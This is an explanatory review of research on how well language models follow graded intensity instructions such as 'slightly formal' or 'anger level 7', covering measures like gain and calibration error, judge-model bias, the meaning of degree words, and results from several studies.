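# How reliably language models follow graded intensity instructions in prompts

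## What a graded instruction asks for and how to tell whether it was followed

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written instruction, the prompt. Prompts often ask for a certain degree of a quality, such as a slightly warm apology, an extremely positive product description, or an explanation at reading difficulty 3 out of 10. Such a prompt is a *graded instruction*. The quality it names is the *attribute*, and a word that sets the amount, such as "slightly", "very" or "extremely", is a *degree word*. Researchers test graded instructions by asking a model for several degrees of one attribute and measuring how much of that attribute each output shows. Most published tests used models from 2023 to 2025 or small open models, so their figures may not hold for the models people use in late 2026.

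A user asks a model for slightly formal, fairly formal and extremely formal versions of an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) give email as a typical case in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, since writers adjust formality to the purpose and the recipient. The user implicitly expects formality to rise enough from one version to the next that a colleague reading any two without labels could tell which is which. The extremely formal version should be near the top of the range for formal emails, well above the model's usual polite register. When the user writes to a bank the next day, "slightly formal" should mean roughly the same level of formality as before.

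To check whether a model followed a graded instruction, an experimenter needs two numbers for each output. The *requested level* is the degree specified in the prompt, expressed as a position on a scale, such as 1 to 7. The *measured intensity* is how much of the attribute the text shows, according to a formula, a trained scorer, a judge model (a language model that scores or compares texts) or human raters.

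### Order, distinguishability, gain, calibration error and spread

The weakest demand is *order*, meaning that a higher requested level should give a higher measured intensity. Researchers usually test it with a correlation, often a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which measures how well two rankings agree and ignores the size of the steps. A rise from 3.0 to 3.1 to 3.2 therefore gets the same rank correlation as a rise from 1 to 4 to 7.

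*Distinguishability* is how often someone can tell apart outputs from two neighbouring requested levels. It can be measured as the chance that a random text from the higher level scores above a random text from the lower one. At 50%, the two levels are the same for practical purposes, and a user who changes a 6 to a 7 is as likely to get a lower-scoring text as a higher-scoring one.

*Gain* is the slope of measured intensity against requested level when both use the same scale. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, compute it prompt by prompt. They take one prompt x, request every level t on a grid, measure the intensity a(x, t) of each output and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line is

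slope(x) = Σ (t − t̄) · (a(x, t) − ā(x)) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where both sums run over the requested levels, t̄ is the mean requested level and ā(x) is the mean measured intensity for that prompt. The gain is the average of slope(x) over all prompts. At a gain of 1, one more step in the request brings one more step in the output. At 0 the model ignores the degree altogether, and above 1 it exaggerates the differences. If every prompt gets the same grid of levels, the gain equals the slope through the level averages, so a reader can work it out by hand from a table of means.

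*Calibration error* is the distance between the requested level and the measured intensity. An output that shows less of the attribute than the prompt asked for is an *undershoot*, and one that shows more is an *overshoot*. A gain below 1 can produce either. On a scale from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant), a shallow line through neutral undershoots at both ends. On a formality scale from 1 to 7, the same shallow line overshoots at the bottom and undershoots at the top. Experimenters also differ in what they average. Zhou and colleagues compare the mean rating at each level with its target, so scatter among the texts can cancel out, whereas measuring the distance for each text would count it.

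*Spread* is how much measured intensity varies across topics or repeated runs at one requested level. Asking again may help if repeated runs differ, but it will not help if the variation is across topics, as when "slightly formal" produces one level of formality for boilers and another for bank loans.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. If its outputs are always two points above the requested level, the order is perfect and the gain is 1, but every output misses its target. If its averages are exactly right at all seven levels but single texts vary around them with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is again 1, but a text from the higher of two neighbouring levels scores higher than one from the lower only about 64% of the time. A model could also have a poor gain and still separate neighbouring levels well. With steps of only 0.26 between levels and a standard deviation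 of 0.1, the text from the higher level would score higher about 97% of the time.

Kim and Khalid found one such mismatch when they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, to follow numerical targets for emotional tone. The correlation between requested and measured pleasantness was 0.94, which would have looked like success if reported alone, but the gain was 0.26. They describe the curve as "ordered but shallow".

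### An invented example with seven levels

The following numbers are invented. An experimenter asks a model many times for text at each formality level from 1 to 7 and scores each text on the same scale. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 at every requested level. The last column assumes the scores are normally distributed.

| Requested level | Mean measured intensity | Measured minus requested | Chance of beating the level below |
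|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | +2.0 | – |
| 2 | 3.2 | +1.2 | 59% |
| 3 | 3.3 | +0.3 | 55% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 80% |
| 5 | 5.4 | +0.4 | 95% |
| 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 55% |
| 7 | 5.6 | −1.4 | 55% |

The means never fall as the requested level rises, so the order is perfect, and their correlation with the requested levels is about 0.95. The correlation over single texts is lower, about 0.83, because individual texts scatter around the means. Papers do not always make clear which of the two they report. The gain is 14.5 / 28, or about 0.52, so the output moves roughly half as far as the request. The mean calibration error is about 0.8 points, but almost all of it comes from the ends of the scale, and the error is small for requests of 3, 4 or 5.

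The last column matters most to someone choosing a level. Levels 5, 6 and 7 are nearly interchangeable, and so are levels 1, 2 and 3, but almost any reader would notice the jump from 4 to 5. The seven levels therefore produce about three kinds of text. This is an example of *collapse*, in which many requested levels yield only a few distinguishable kinds of output. A stricter threshold of 90% separation would group level 4 with levels 1 to 3, leaving two kinds.

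In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from October 2025, that architects should spend "slightly", "substantially" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and recorded the share of time the model then set. He tested ten degree words, with 30 runs each. The rank correlation between the words' expected strength and the result was 0.845, but the ten words produced only five distinct medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% in all 120 runs at the most deterministic setting, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". More random sampling widened the distributions but did not change the pattern. The model reproduced exact figures when given them, so the distinctions are lost when it converts words into numbers. The experiment covers only one model and measures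 a numerical action rather than text, but it shows that a model can achieve a fairly high correlation while treating four different degree words the same.

A table like the one above does not show two other kinds of failure. A *side effect* is a change in an attribute that the prompt did not mention, as when a model reaches the requested formality but also doubles the length of the email. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate side effects from miscalibration in the error they compute. *Drift* is the gradual loss of a requested level over the turns of a conversation, and only a test that measures every turn can find it. A user tends to set the level once, at the start, and expects it to hold, but a tutoring program that begins in very simple Spanish may, by the twentieth message, write much as it would for anyone.

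### Four ways to measure intensity

Each way of measuring intensity introduces its own error into the five figures. The discussion so far has ignored this error by treating the measured intensity as the true intensity.

A formula scores a text by counting its features. Zhou and colleagues measure conciseness by the number of words. Chang and colleagues measure reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with sentence length and syllables per word, and formality with a score based on the mix of parts of speech. They chose rule-based measures because these can be audited and always give the same text the same score. But the scores may not match what readers perceive. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with human judgments of plain-language summaries and found that most of them, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlate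 poorly with those judgments. The best language model it tested reached a correlation of 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared measures over five datasets, and model-based ones again beat the formulas, though their highest correlation was only 0.73.

Readability formulas also add variation of their own to the scores. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) derives, for a simple statistical model of how topics generate words, that a long text's score depends only on its mix of topics. Real texts are messier than that model, but the result gives a reason to expect that a plain explanation of photosynthesis will score as harder than an equally plain one about dogs. An experimenter who relies on the formula will then attribute the difference to the language model.

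A trained scorer is a smaller model that has learned from texts with human ratings to predict the rating of a new text. It can pick up on wording that formulas miss, but its accuracy depends on its training data and usually varies by attribute. Kim and Khalid's scorer agreed with human ratings at 0.79 for pleasantness and 0.55 for arousal (how activated the emotion is), on an index where 1 is exact agreement. They warn that part of the instability they saw in arousal may therefore be measurement noise. Uncertain predictions also tend to fall close to the average, which by itself flattens the slope. And because they used the same kind of scorer to train the model and to grade it, any bias in the scorer affects both steps. A second scorer with a different architecture found the same undershoot, which is some evidence that it is real, but they had no human readers to confirm it.

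The most common choice is now a judge model. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to rate the outputs of prompts such as "formality: 2/7" on a scale from 1 to 7, with human ratings as a check. A judge needs no training data and can rate any attribute that has a name. But judges tend not to use the whole scale, so they may give the same number to neighbouring levels that a reader could tell apart. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoid extreme ratings and favour the middle. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings of answer quality clustered near the top instead, with frequent ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better of two answers a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of cases, and at least one rating in five differed from the score the judge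 gave that answer most often. Where the scores cluster probably depends on the attribute.

A judge model that compresses its scores could make a model's gain look much lower than it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judge scores with human labels for 1,548 combinations of essay and trait, and reports slopes from 0.29 to 0.44. If a judge compressed formality as much, a model with a true gain of 1 would appear to have a gain of 0.29 to 0.44, and the invented model above, measured at 0.52, would actually be exaggerating, with a true gain above 1. Essay grading is a different task, and noise in the human labels accounts for some of the flattening, so dividing published gains by 0.4 would not be a valid correction. But a low gain is weak evidence of undershoot if nobody has checked the judge's slope.

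Judge models' ratings also depend on things that should not affect them. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judge models tend to favour certain scores, and that their ratings can change with the order of the rubric, the labels of the scores and, above all, the score attached to a reference answer. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated with length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters, so a judge asked to rate wordiness can end up largely rating length. Using several judges, or swapping the order of the texts, does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

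It helps to know which kind of error a judge makes. A constant bias adds to calibration error but doesn't change gain. Compression lowers gain, and random noise makes neighbouring levels harder to tell apart without changing the average slope. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which tests judges of sentiment and toxicity under twelve combinations of prompt and rating scale, sensibly reports bias and absolute error separately. An alternative to ratings is to ask which of two texts has more of the attribute. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 make these comparisons and turned its choices into scores with the Elo method, used to rank chess players. The scores closely matched human preferences. But they are relative, so someone still has to decide which score counts as a 7. As Zhou and colleagues note, there is no standard for the absolute intensity of an attribute.

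Human ratings are the standard for checking the other measures, at least for attributes that depend on how a text strikes a reader. Human raters are slow and expensive, and a single rater is noisy. In the essay data, one person's rating predicted another's with a slope of only about 0.50. Averaging over several raters reduces that noise, but it doesn't remove errors that raters share. For example, readability judgments shift with the topic of the text.

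### What the degree words are worth

Even a perfect measurement would leave a difficulty with calibration error, since the experimenter must first decide what number "slightly" stands for. Ordinary usage gives only a rough answer. Earp, Fox and Kaplan (2019), in *Evaluating Qualifiers in Rating Scales*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, had just under 400 people per word say on a slider from 0 to 100 how much each term meant. The three words of the email example came out well apart, and in order:

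| Word | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| slightly | 18 | 21 |
| fairly | 51 | 17 |
| very | 77 | 15 |
| extremely | 95 | 18 |

People largely agree about the order of intensity words, but less about the numbers they assign to them. When Earp and colleagues asked which of "very" and "extremely" suggests more, 92% chose "extremely". A standard deviation of 21 around a median of 18 is large, though some of that spread surely comes from careless answers, since even "not at all" had a standard deviation of 26. The same slider also puts "mildly" at 31 and "somewhat" at 42, which suggests that people separate three of the four words that Claude Haiku 4.5 treated alike. The evidence is indirect, though, because rating a word is a different task from setting a share of working time, and Tabach had no human comparison.

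The value people give a phrase also depends on the subject. Peasgood, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *The role of response domain and scale label in the quantitative interpretation*, asked 1,377 adults in the UK to place phrases such as "a little bit" and "quite a bit" on a slider. Participants gave the phrases lower values for loneliness than for happiness. Age and having English as a second language also affected the values, but less than the subject did. Earp and colleagues add that a word's value may depend on the other words offered.

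In *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, Hersh and Caramazza (1976) describe Mosier's 1941 model, in which a word's meaning is the sum of a constant, a part that varies with the person and a part that varies with the context. They also report Cliff's 1959 finding that adverbs behave like multipliers. The rating of "extremely lovable" is close to the value of "lovable" times a fixed factor for "extremely", plus a constant. On that account, "very" moves a strong adjective further than a weak one, so "very" alone has no single position on a scale. Hersh and Caramazza argue that such a word covers a region with soft edges rather than an exact point. If they are right, an output a few points from the median still follows the instruction.

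Experimenters still have to decide which numbers each degree word stands for. Chang and colleagues had models rewrite existing texts, and their prompts said "slightly" for a change of less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, "much" for more than 0.5, and no degree word in between. They expected this choice alone to cause some miscalibration, and to reduce its effect they sorted requests and results into the same coarse bins before computing the error. Their prompts asked for a change from a given text ("slightly more formal"), whereas the email request was for a place on the scale ("slightly formal"). If an experimenter spaced "slightly", "fairly" and "extremely" evenly, at 25, 50 and 75, a model that matched the survey medians exactly would be scored as off by 7, 1 and 20 points.

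Gain and calibration error depend on how far apart one places the degree words on a scale, but order and distinguishability do not. Gain and calibration error are therefore more trustworthy when the prompt gives a number instead of a degree word, as in "formality 2 out of 7", although the user and the experimenter must still agree on what a 1 and a 7 look like.

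## Whether models understand "slightly", "very" and "not very"

A model that misreads "slightly" can write a slightly formal email only by luck, so it makes sense to test whether models understand degree words before testing whether they follow instructions that use them. Linguists treat a degree word as moving a threshold. In an example from *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021), Mary must be much taller to count as "extremely tall" than to count as "somewhat tall". An experimenter can therefore vary the height and record where a model begins to accept each phrase.

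Early language models did poorly on questions about adjectives and degree. In *Adjective Scale Probe* (2023), Liu, Xiang and Ding gave BERT, DeBERTa and T0 eight tests of adjective meaning. On most of them, the models scored lower than a program that always gives the most common answer. *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (2023) reports that BERT and RoBERTa had some success predicting degree adverbs and distinguishing them from negation, but only when given up to 40 words of preceding text.

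### How a MASP question works

The largest test of degree words so far comes from Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*. They wrote over 80,000 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and put them to 11 models released between 2023 and early 2025. Each question has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis has to be true if the premise is. One premise reads:

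*A 120 cm plant is tall, and an 80 cm plant is short.*

The hypothesis is then "An α cm plant is very tall", where α runs from 60 to 140 in steps of 2. Other versions replace "very" with "really", "extremely", "relatively", "slightly" or "somewhat", or leave the degree word out. The negated versions are "not very tall" and "very not tall". The result for each phrase is a curve showing how often a model answered "entailment" at each height.

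The human participants, 80 for Chinese and 40 for English, did a different task. They read the same premise and filled in two blanks: "A slightly tall plant is between __ cm and __ cm." Their task did not include the negated phrases.

### Words that strengthen and words that weaken

Gao and colleagues report no accuracy figures, which would be hard to calculate because their answer key doesn't specify how far each word moves the threshold. Instead, they report the correlation between the human curve and the model's curve for each word. The table below shows the average correlation for the strengthening words ("very", "really" and "extremely") and for the weakening words. A dash means that at least one correlation in the group is undefined because the model didn't answer "entailment" for that phrase at any height.

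| Model | Chinese, strengthening | Chinese, weakening | English, strengthening | English, weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.73 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
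| Mistral-Small | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.60 | 0.54 | – | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The English weakening column leaves out "somewhat" because all 11 models have the same published figure for "somewhat tall" as for plain "tall", which is almost certainly a copying error. The Chinese results for Mistral-Small and Mistral-Large are also suspiciously similar, with a difference of 0.01 on one degree word and none on the other five.

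In Chinese, nine of the ten models with complete figures match people better on strengthening words than on weakening ones. In English, five of seven do. The gap is large for some models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, but Gemini 2.0 Flash has almost no gap in English, with correlations of 0.80 for "slightly" and 0.78 for "very". Language matters about as much as the type of word. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, matches people well in English but poorly in Chinese.

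As before, the correlation can be high even when a model's acceptance rates differ from people's. A model that accepted "very tall" half as often as people did at every height would still have a correlation of 1.

### Whether the models are wrong about "slightly"

The asymmetry comes from the top of the height scale. For weakening words, the human curves peaked at around 110 cm and then fell, evidently because people think a 140 cm plant is too tall to be "slightly tall". The models' curves kept rising with height. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't understand that such words weaken the adjective.

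I would put at least as much weight on another explanation, that the models read "slightly tall" as "at least slightly tall". In strict logic a very tall plant is at least slightly tall, just as someone with five children has at least two. The models had to judge entailment, which invites this strict reading, while people had to give an upper limit for every phrase on their form. The paper's own answer key sets no upper limit for "slightly tall" and counts every height above a certain point as entailed, so by that key the models' rising curves are correct and the human curves are not.

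The dashes in the table suggest something similar. The premise about the two plants doesn't define *slightly* or *very* tall, so a cautious reader could answer "not entailment" every time. Qwen2.5-72B did exactly that in English for "very", "really", "extremely" and "slightly". The model must have some idea what strengthening words mean, since its correlations for them in Chinese were between 0.75 and 0.83. DeepSeek-R1 may instead have had some answers cut off, because it reasons at length before it answers and the experimenters limited every reply to 200 tokens (word pieces).

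Gao and colleagues checked whether the wording of the question mattered. On a sample of 500 sentence pairs, five models' answers agreed across four wordings at rates between 0.970 and 0.992. But one of the wordings, "Is the premise true based on the hypothesis?", reverses the question. This makes the high agreement less reassuring, because a model that gives the same answers to a question and its reverse is probably not attending closely to either.

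### What the fitted curves add

To compare people and models in more detail, Gao and colleagues fitted one equation to the curves of the human participants and of five models:

f(x) = A / (1 + e^(B(x − C))) + amp · e^(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here x is the height and f(x) is the share of "entailment" answers. The first term is an S-shaped curve that levels off at A and reaches half of A at x = C; B sets its steepness. The second term is a bump centred on μ, with width σ and amplitude amp. It lets the curve fall at the tallest heights, as the human curve for "slightly tall" does. The equation accounted for 71% to 91% of the variation in data held back from the fit.

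The authors interpret A as confidence, C as the threshold for accepting a phrase, and σ as the precision of the judgements. People and models differed on all three:

- **Confidence.** In people it generally rose with the strength of the word. In the models it was highest for plain "tall" and lower for both weaker and stronger phrases.
- **Threshold.** It moved up for strengthening words in both groups. In people most of the change happened within one or two neighbouring words, while in the models it was spread more evenly.
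- **Precision.** People's judgements became more concentrated as the words became stronger. Most models showed no steady trend.

The difference in confidence may simply be because the premise already contains the word "tall". A hypothesis with "tall" alone nearly repeats the premise, whereas one with "very tall" goes beyond it.

The threshold result is the most relevant to graded instructions. If the models' thresholds move gradually from word to word, the models are separating neighbouring degree words at least as evenly as people do. That result does not predict the collapse that Tabach found in Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the order of the weakest words is doubtful, because Gao and colleagues ranked "somewhat" below "slightly" by intuition, while the American survey respondents described earlier put "somewhat" well above "slightly".

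Two of the parameters are also harder to interpret than their names suggest. The paper describes C as the height where acceptance passes 50%, but the S-curve equals A/2 at C, so this holds only if A is 1 and the bump contributes nothing there. The other parameter, σ, is the width of the bump, so the data barely constrain it for a phrase like "extremely tall", whose curve may have hardly any bump. For such a phrase, the steepness B would better measure how sharply a model separates yes from no.

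### "Not very tall" and "very not tall"

The paper's abstract lists negated degree words among the things that models fail to understand, but according to its results section, the models have "a clear understanding of the negated modifier". The curves support the results section. Acceptance of "not very tall" declined towards the upper end of the scale, while acceptance of "very not tall" fell earlier and more steeply, closer to the curve for "very short". A model that responded only to the presence of "not" and "very" would have treated the two phrases alike.

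It is unknown how closely the models match people, because Gao and colleagues collected no human answers for these phrases. The "expected" human curves in their charts come from a formula based on Hersh and Caramazza's 1976 work. Gao and colleagues also report no accuracy or correlation figures for negation.

It is also unclear how a model should interpret "not very". Logically, "not very tall" covers every height below very tall, including fairly tall, but it usually suggests a height lower than that. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), which takes its examples from a standard grammar of English, classes "not very confident" as a phrase in which "not very" reduces the degree and does not negate the whole sentence. A manager who asks for a "not very formal" invitation would probably be annoyed by a fairly formal one, although it satisfies the literal request. The problem also affects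 experiments on generation. Zhou and colleagues tried a fixed list of ten degree words, and its lower half consists of phrases such as "very not" and "a little bit not".

Negation still lowers models' accuracy in more recent tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probable". Pooled over the English tests, accuracy was 71% for questions beginning "Is it true that" and 58% for those beginning "Is it false that". However, several of the models are tiny, and the negation applies to the question rather than to a degree word.

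### Newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of MASP on newer models. Newer models may do better, since Gao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on general benchmarks tended to match people more closely. But the tendency is loose, as Mistral-7B matched people better than the much larger Mistral-Large on every English phrase.

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a language model rated a person's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". The ratings for the two words differed by 2.20 points among people and by 3.58 points for the model, which gave "only" sentences the maximum rating every time. Neither is a degree word, so this is weak evidence about "slightly", but it hints that models may still exaggerate the size of a word's effect even when they get its direction right.

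### From comprehension to output

If models understand weakening words less well, they should follow "slightly" less well than "extremely". No generation study seems to have isolated that comparison. Chang and colleagues used both "slightly" and "much" in their prompts, but their main results combine the two. Zhou and colleagues report errors by attribute, not by word.

Tabach's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest, though its output is a number rather than text. The four weakest words all produced 50% and the stronger ones spread over three higher values, which seems to support the prediction. But the prompts did not state the current share of time, so the model had to guess the starting point for "slightly more". Tabach also ran no prompt without a degree word, so 50% may be the model's default answer to any request for an increase.

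In a second set of runs, the prompt did state the current share, and the results depended heavily on it:

| Current share | What happened at the most deterministic setting |
|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | The weaker and stronger words produced changes about 40 points apart |
| 50% | The gap shrank to 5 points |
| 75% | All ten words led to 80% |
| 89% | The five weaker words always produced a small increase; most of the stronger words usually produced no change |

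When the prompt gave a starting share of 10% or less, the rank correlation between the words' expected strength and the result was above 0.91, compared with 0.845 when it gave no starting share. So some of the apparent confusion about degree words may have come from information missing from the prompt.

At 89% the asymmetry is reversed. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs, and "dramatically" produced one only once. The model typically replied that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Drastically" was the exception, raising the share in 28 of 30 runs, typically to about 91%. A user who wanted a large increase near the limit would therefore have done worse with most strong words than with "slightly". It is hard to call any of these choices mistakes without human answers to the same prompts, but they are evidence against a general rule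 that models follow weakening words less well.

There is even less evidence for text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini substantially changed the meaning of essays even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. This is consistent with the model being bad at following mild requests, but the study measured changes in overall meaning, not in the degree of a particular attribute.

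The strict reading of "slightly" predicts that models will overshoot, not just that they will do worse. If a model takes "slightly formal" to mean "at least slightly formal", a very formal email satisfies the request. But a model that understands the phrase and tends to write formally would overshoot too. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask the same model to write slightly formal emails and then to pick the slightly formal one from a set that runs from casual to stiff. If it picks correctly but writes too formally, the problem is its writing habits rather than its understanding of the word.

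## Ten degrees of anger, happiness, formality, clarity and conciseness

The comprehension tests don't measure how much anger or formality a model puts into its own writing. Zhou and colleagues measured this using ten levels, from 0 to 9, for each of five attributes: anger, happiness, formality, clarity (which they call understandability) and conciseness. They tested Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models first came out in 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it shows how much the results depend on the phrase that names each level.

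GPT-4-turbo wrote the questions, 300 per attribute. The anger questions are accusations, for example that the model left the kitchen in a mess. The formality questions are about topics like photosynthesis or making pizza, and the clarity questions are about topics like black holes or existentialism. The prompt specified a three-sentence paragraph and described the tone or style with a phrase such as "mildly annoyed". It did not include the number of the level.

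### From comparisons to ratings

For every attribute except conciseness, which is a word count, Zhou and colleagues used the Elo method. It has four steps:

1. They took a sample of 300 texts as a library. GPT-4 read pairs of texts and picked the one with more of the attribute.
2. The Elo method converted these choices into ratings. In its standard form, all texts start with the same rating, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. An unexpected win moves more points than an expected one.
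3. They rated each further text by comparing it with library texts of similar rating, since comparing a furious text with a serene one reveals very little. In a simulation, this took as few as a third of the comparisons that other ways of pairing needed.
4. They checked the ratings against human choices.

The ratings have a direct interpretation. If text A has rating R_A and text B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins the comparison is

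P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the standard method, a text's rating changes by K × (result − P), where K is a constant, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and P is the predicted probability of a win. With K = 32, a text rated 1,400 gains about 24 points for beating one rated 1,600 and 16 for beating one with the same rating. Zhou and colleagues do not report their K.

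In the human check, people read pairs of texts at various rating distances and chose the more intense one. They picked the higher-rated text about as often as the formula predicts, over a wide range of distances. The match was worse when GPT-3.5 made the comparisons instead of GPT-4. The human results are good evidence that the ratings reflect differences readers perceive, though the paper doesn't report the number of annotators or pairs. It also doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders, a common precaution because judge models can favour whichever text comes first.

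### How far apart the ten levels are

To illustrate the anger scale, Zhou and colleagues sorted texts into ten bins, each 140 points wide, and printed a typical sentence from each. Five of them are:

| Level | Mean rating | Typical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 860 | "Let's work on this issue together." |
| 3 | 1,289 | "I respect your opinion." |
| 5 | 1,572 | "I'm quite upset about this." |
| 7 | 1,858 | "I can't agree with this at all." |
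| 9 | 2,134 | "I won't tolerate this madness!" |

The formula gives the angrier of two texts 140 points apart a 69% chance of winning. So even if a model hit every target exactly, a reader comparing texts from neighbouring levels would pick the wrong one as angrier almost a third of the time. The chance of a correct choice rises to 83% for texts two levels apart and 92% for texts three levels apart.

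Two texts must be about 382 points apart for a reader to pick the angrier one correctly nine times in ten. At that spacing, the whole range from 860 to 2,134 fits only four levels. It fits seven if being right three times in four is enough. Ten levels of anger are therefore more than most readers could reliably tell apart, whichever model writes the texts.

In these sentences, levels 0 to 4 of the anger scale are all calm or neutral, and anger first appears at level 5. A request for "slightly angry" therefore belongs near the middle of the scale.

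### Two error figures without a unit

Zhou and colleagues chose a lowest and a highest target rating for each attribute, R_min and R_max, after looking through the library. They spaced the ten targets evenly between them:

r*_c = R_min + (c / 9) × (R_max − R_min)

Here c is the requested level and r*_c is its target. If the anger targets ran from 860 to 2,134, for instance, the target for level 3 would be about 1,285. Mean-MAE, their calibration error, is the average distance between the target and the mean rating r_c of the texts at that level:

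Mean-MAE = (1/10) × Σ |r_c − r*_c|

The printed formula leaves out the division by ten, but the text describes an average. Mean-STD is their measure of spread. It is the average, over the ten levels, of the standard deviation s_c of the ratings at each level:

Mean-STD = (1/10) × Σ s_c

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a unit for these figures. The unit can't be single Elo points, because GPT-4's calibration error for anger is 0.51 and the ratings run into the thousands. The most likely unit is one level, which is about 140 Elo points for anger. Hundreds of Elo points would also be plausible for anger, and would make the errors about 30% smaller in levels. But the equivalent unit for conciseness, hundreds of words, doesn't fit, because one of GPT-4's errors would then be 717 words (7.17 in the paper) and the chart's axis ends at 400.

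The rest of this section treats the figures as levels. A model that ignored the phrase and always wrote at the middle of the scale would then have a calibration error of 2.5.

### Ten phrases out of twenty

The ten phrases were not the same for every model. For each attribute, Zhou and colleagues collected 20 candidates with a prompt that asked for phrases on a scale from −9 to 10. The anger list runs from "serenely peaceful" to "utterly livid, maximum anger". Each model answered a separate set of questions with each candidate phrase, and a search then looked for the sequence of ten phrases that gave the lowest value of

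(Mean-MAE + Mean-STD) / ((R_max − R_min) × Relevance)

Relevance is the share of replies that GPT-4-turbo judged to be on topic, so phrases that led the model away from the question scored poorly. To set the weights for the two errors, people compared pairs of charts of the ratings, rather than the texts themselves, and picked the chart that showed better control. The two errors count equally because equal weights agreed best with these choices, at 87%.

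Because of this selection, the scores show how close a model can get to ten evenly spaced targets after an experimenter has tried 20 phrases on it and kept the best ten. Few users would test phrases first, so the scores don't show whether a model gives the right strength when someone just asks for "very formal".

The phrases that worked best were sometimes strange. For level 3 of formality, the best phrase was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. "Neutral" is seventh on the list of 20 candidates, which corresponds to about level 2.8 if the phrases are spread evenly from 0 to 9. "Highly inappropriate" is second, at about 0.5. GPT-4 therefore needed a phrase near the bottom of the scale to produce text that was only fairly informal. This is a single example, but it fits the common impression that such models tend to stay in a polite register.

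Zhou and colleagues add that even the order of the best phrases may differ between models, so a phrase that produces more formal output than another in one model may produce less formal output in a different model. The candidate lists partly explain this. In the anger list, "neutral, balanced emotion" comes after "mildly annoyed". The formality list ends with "imperial", "divine" and "transcendent", which don't really describe degrees of formality, and the conciseness list ends with "cryptic".

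### The same list for every attribute

One list of degree words that works for everything would be much more convenient for users. To build one, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 for common adverbs of degree and kept the ten most frequent answers. The list runs from "extremely not" through "a little bit not" and "a little bit" to "extremely". They tested the list on GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The table shows GPT-4's calibration errors with this list, with its own selected phrases, and with phrases selected on the other five models.

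| Attribute | Selected on GPT-4 | Selected on other models | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Clarity | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

With the fixed list, the error about doubles for anger and is nine times as large for conciseness. For clarity it is 2.01, not much better than the 2.5 of a model that ignores the phrase. Llama 2 70B also did worse on every attribute. Its error rose from 1.50 to 2.02 for anger and from 0.73 to 3.07 for conciseness.

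GPT-4's error of 7.17 exceeds 7.0, the most that any set of answers within the target range could produce, so at some levels its average reply must have been shorter or longer than all of the targets. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for exactly three sentences at every level. A model told to be "extremely not concise" in three sentences must either write very long sentences or break one of the instructions.

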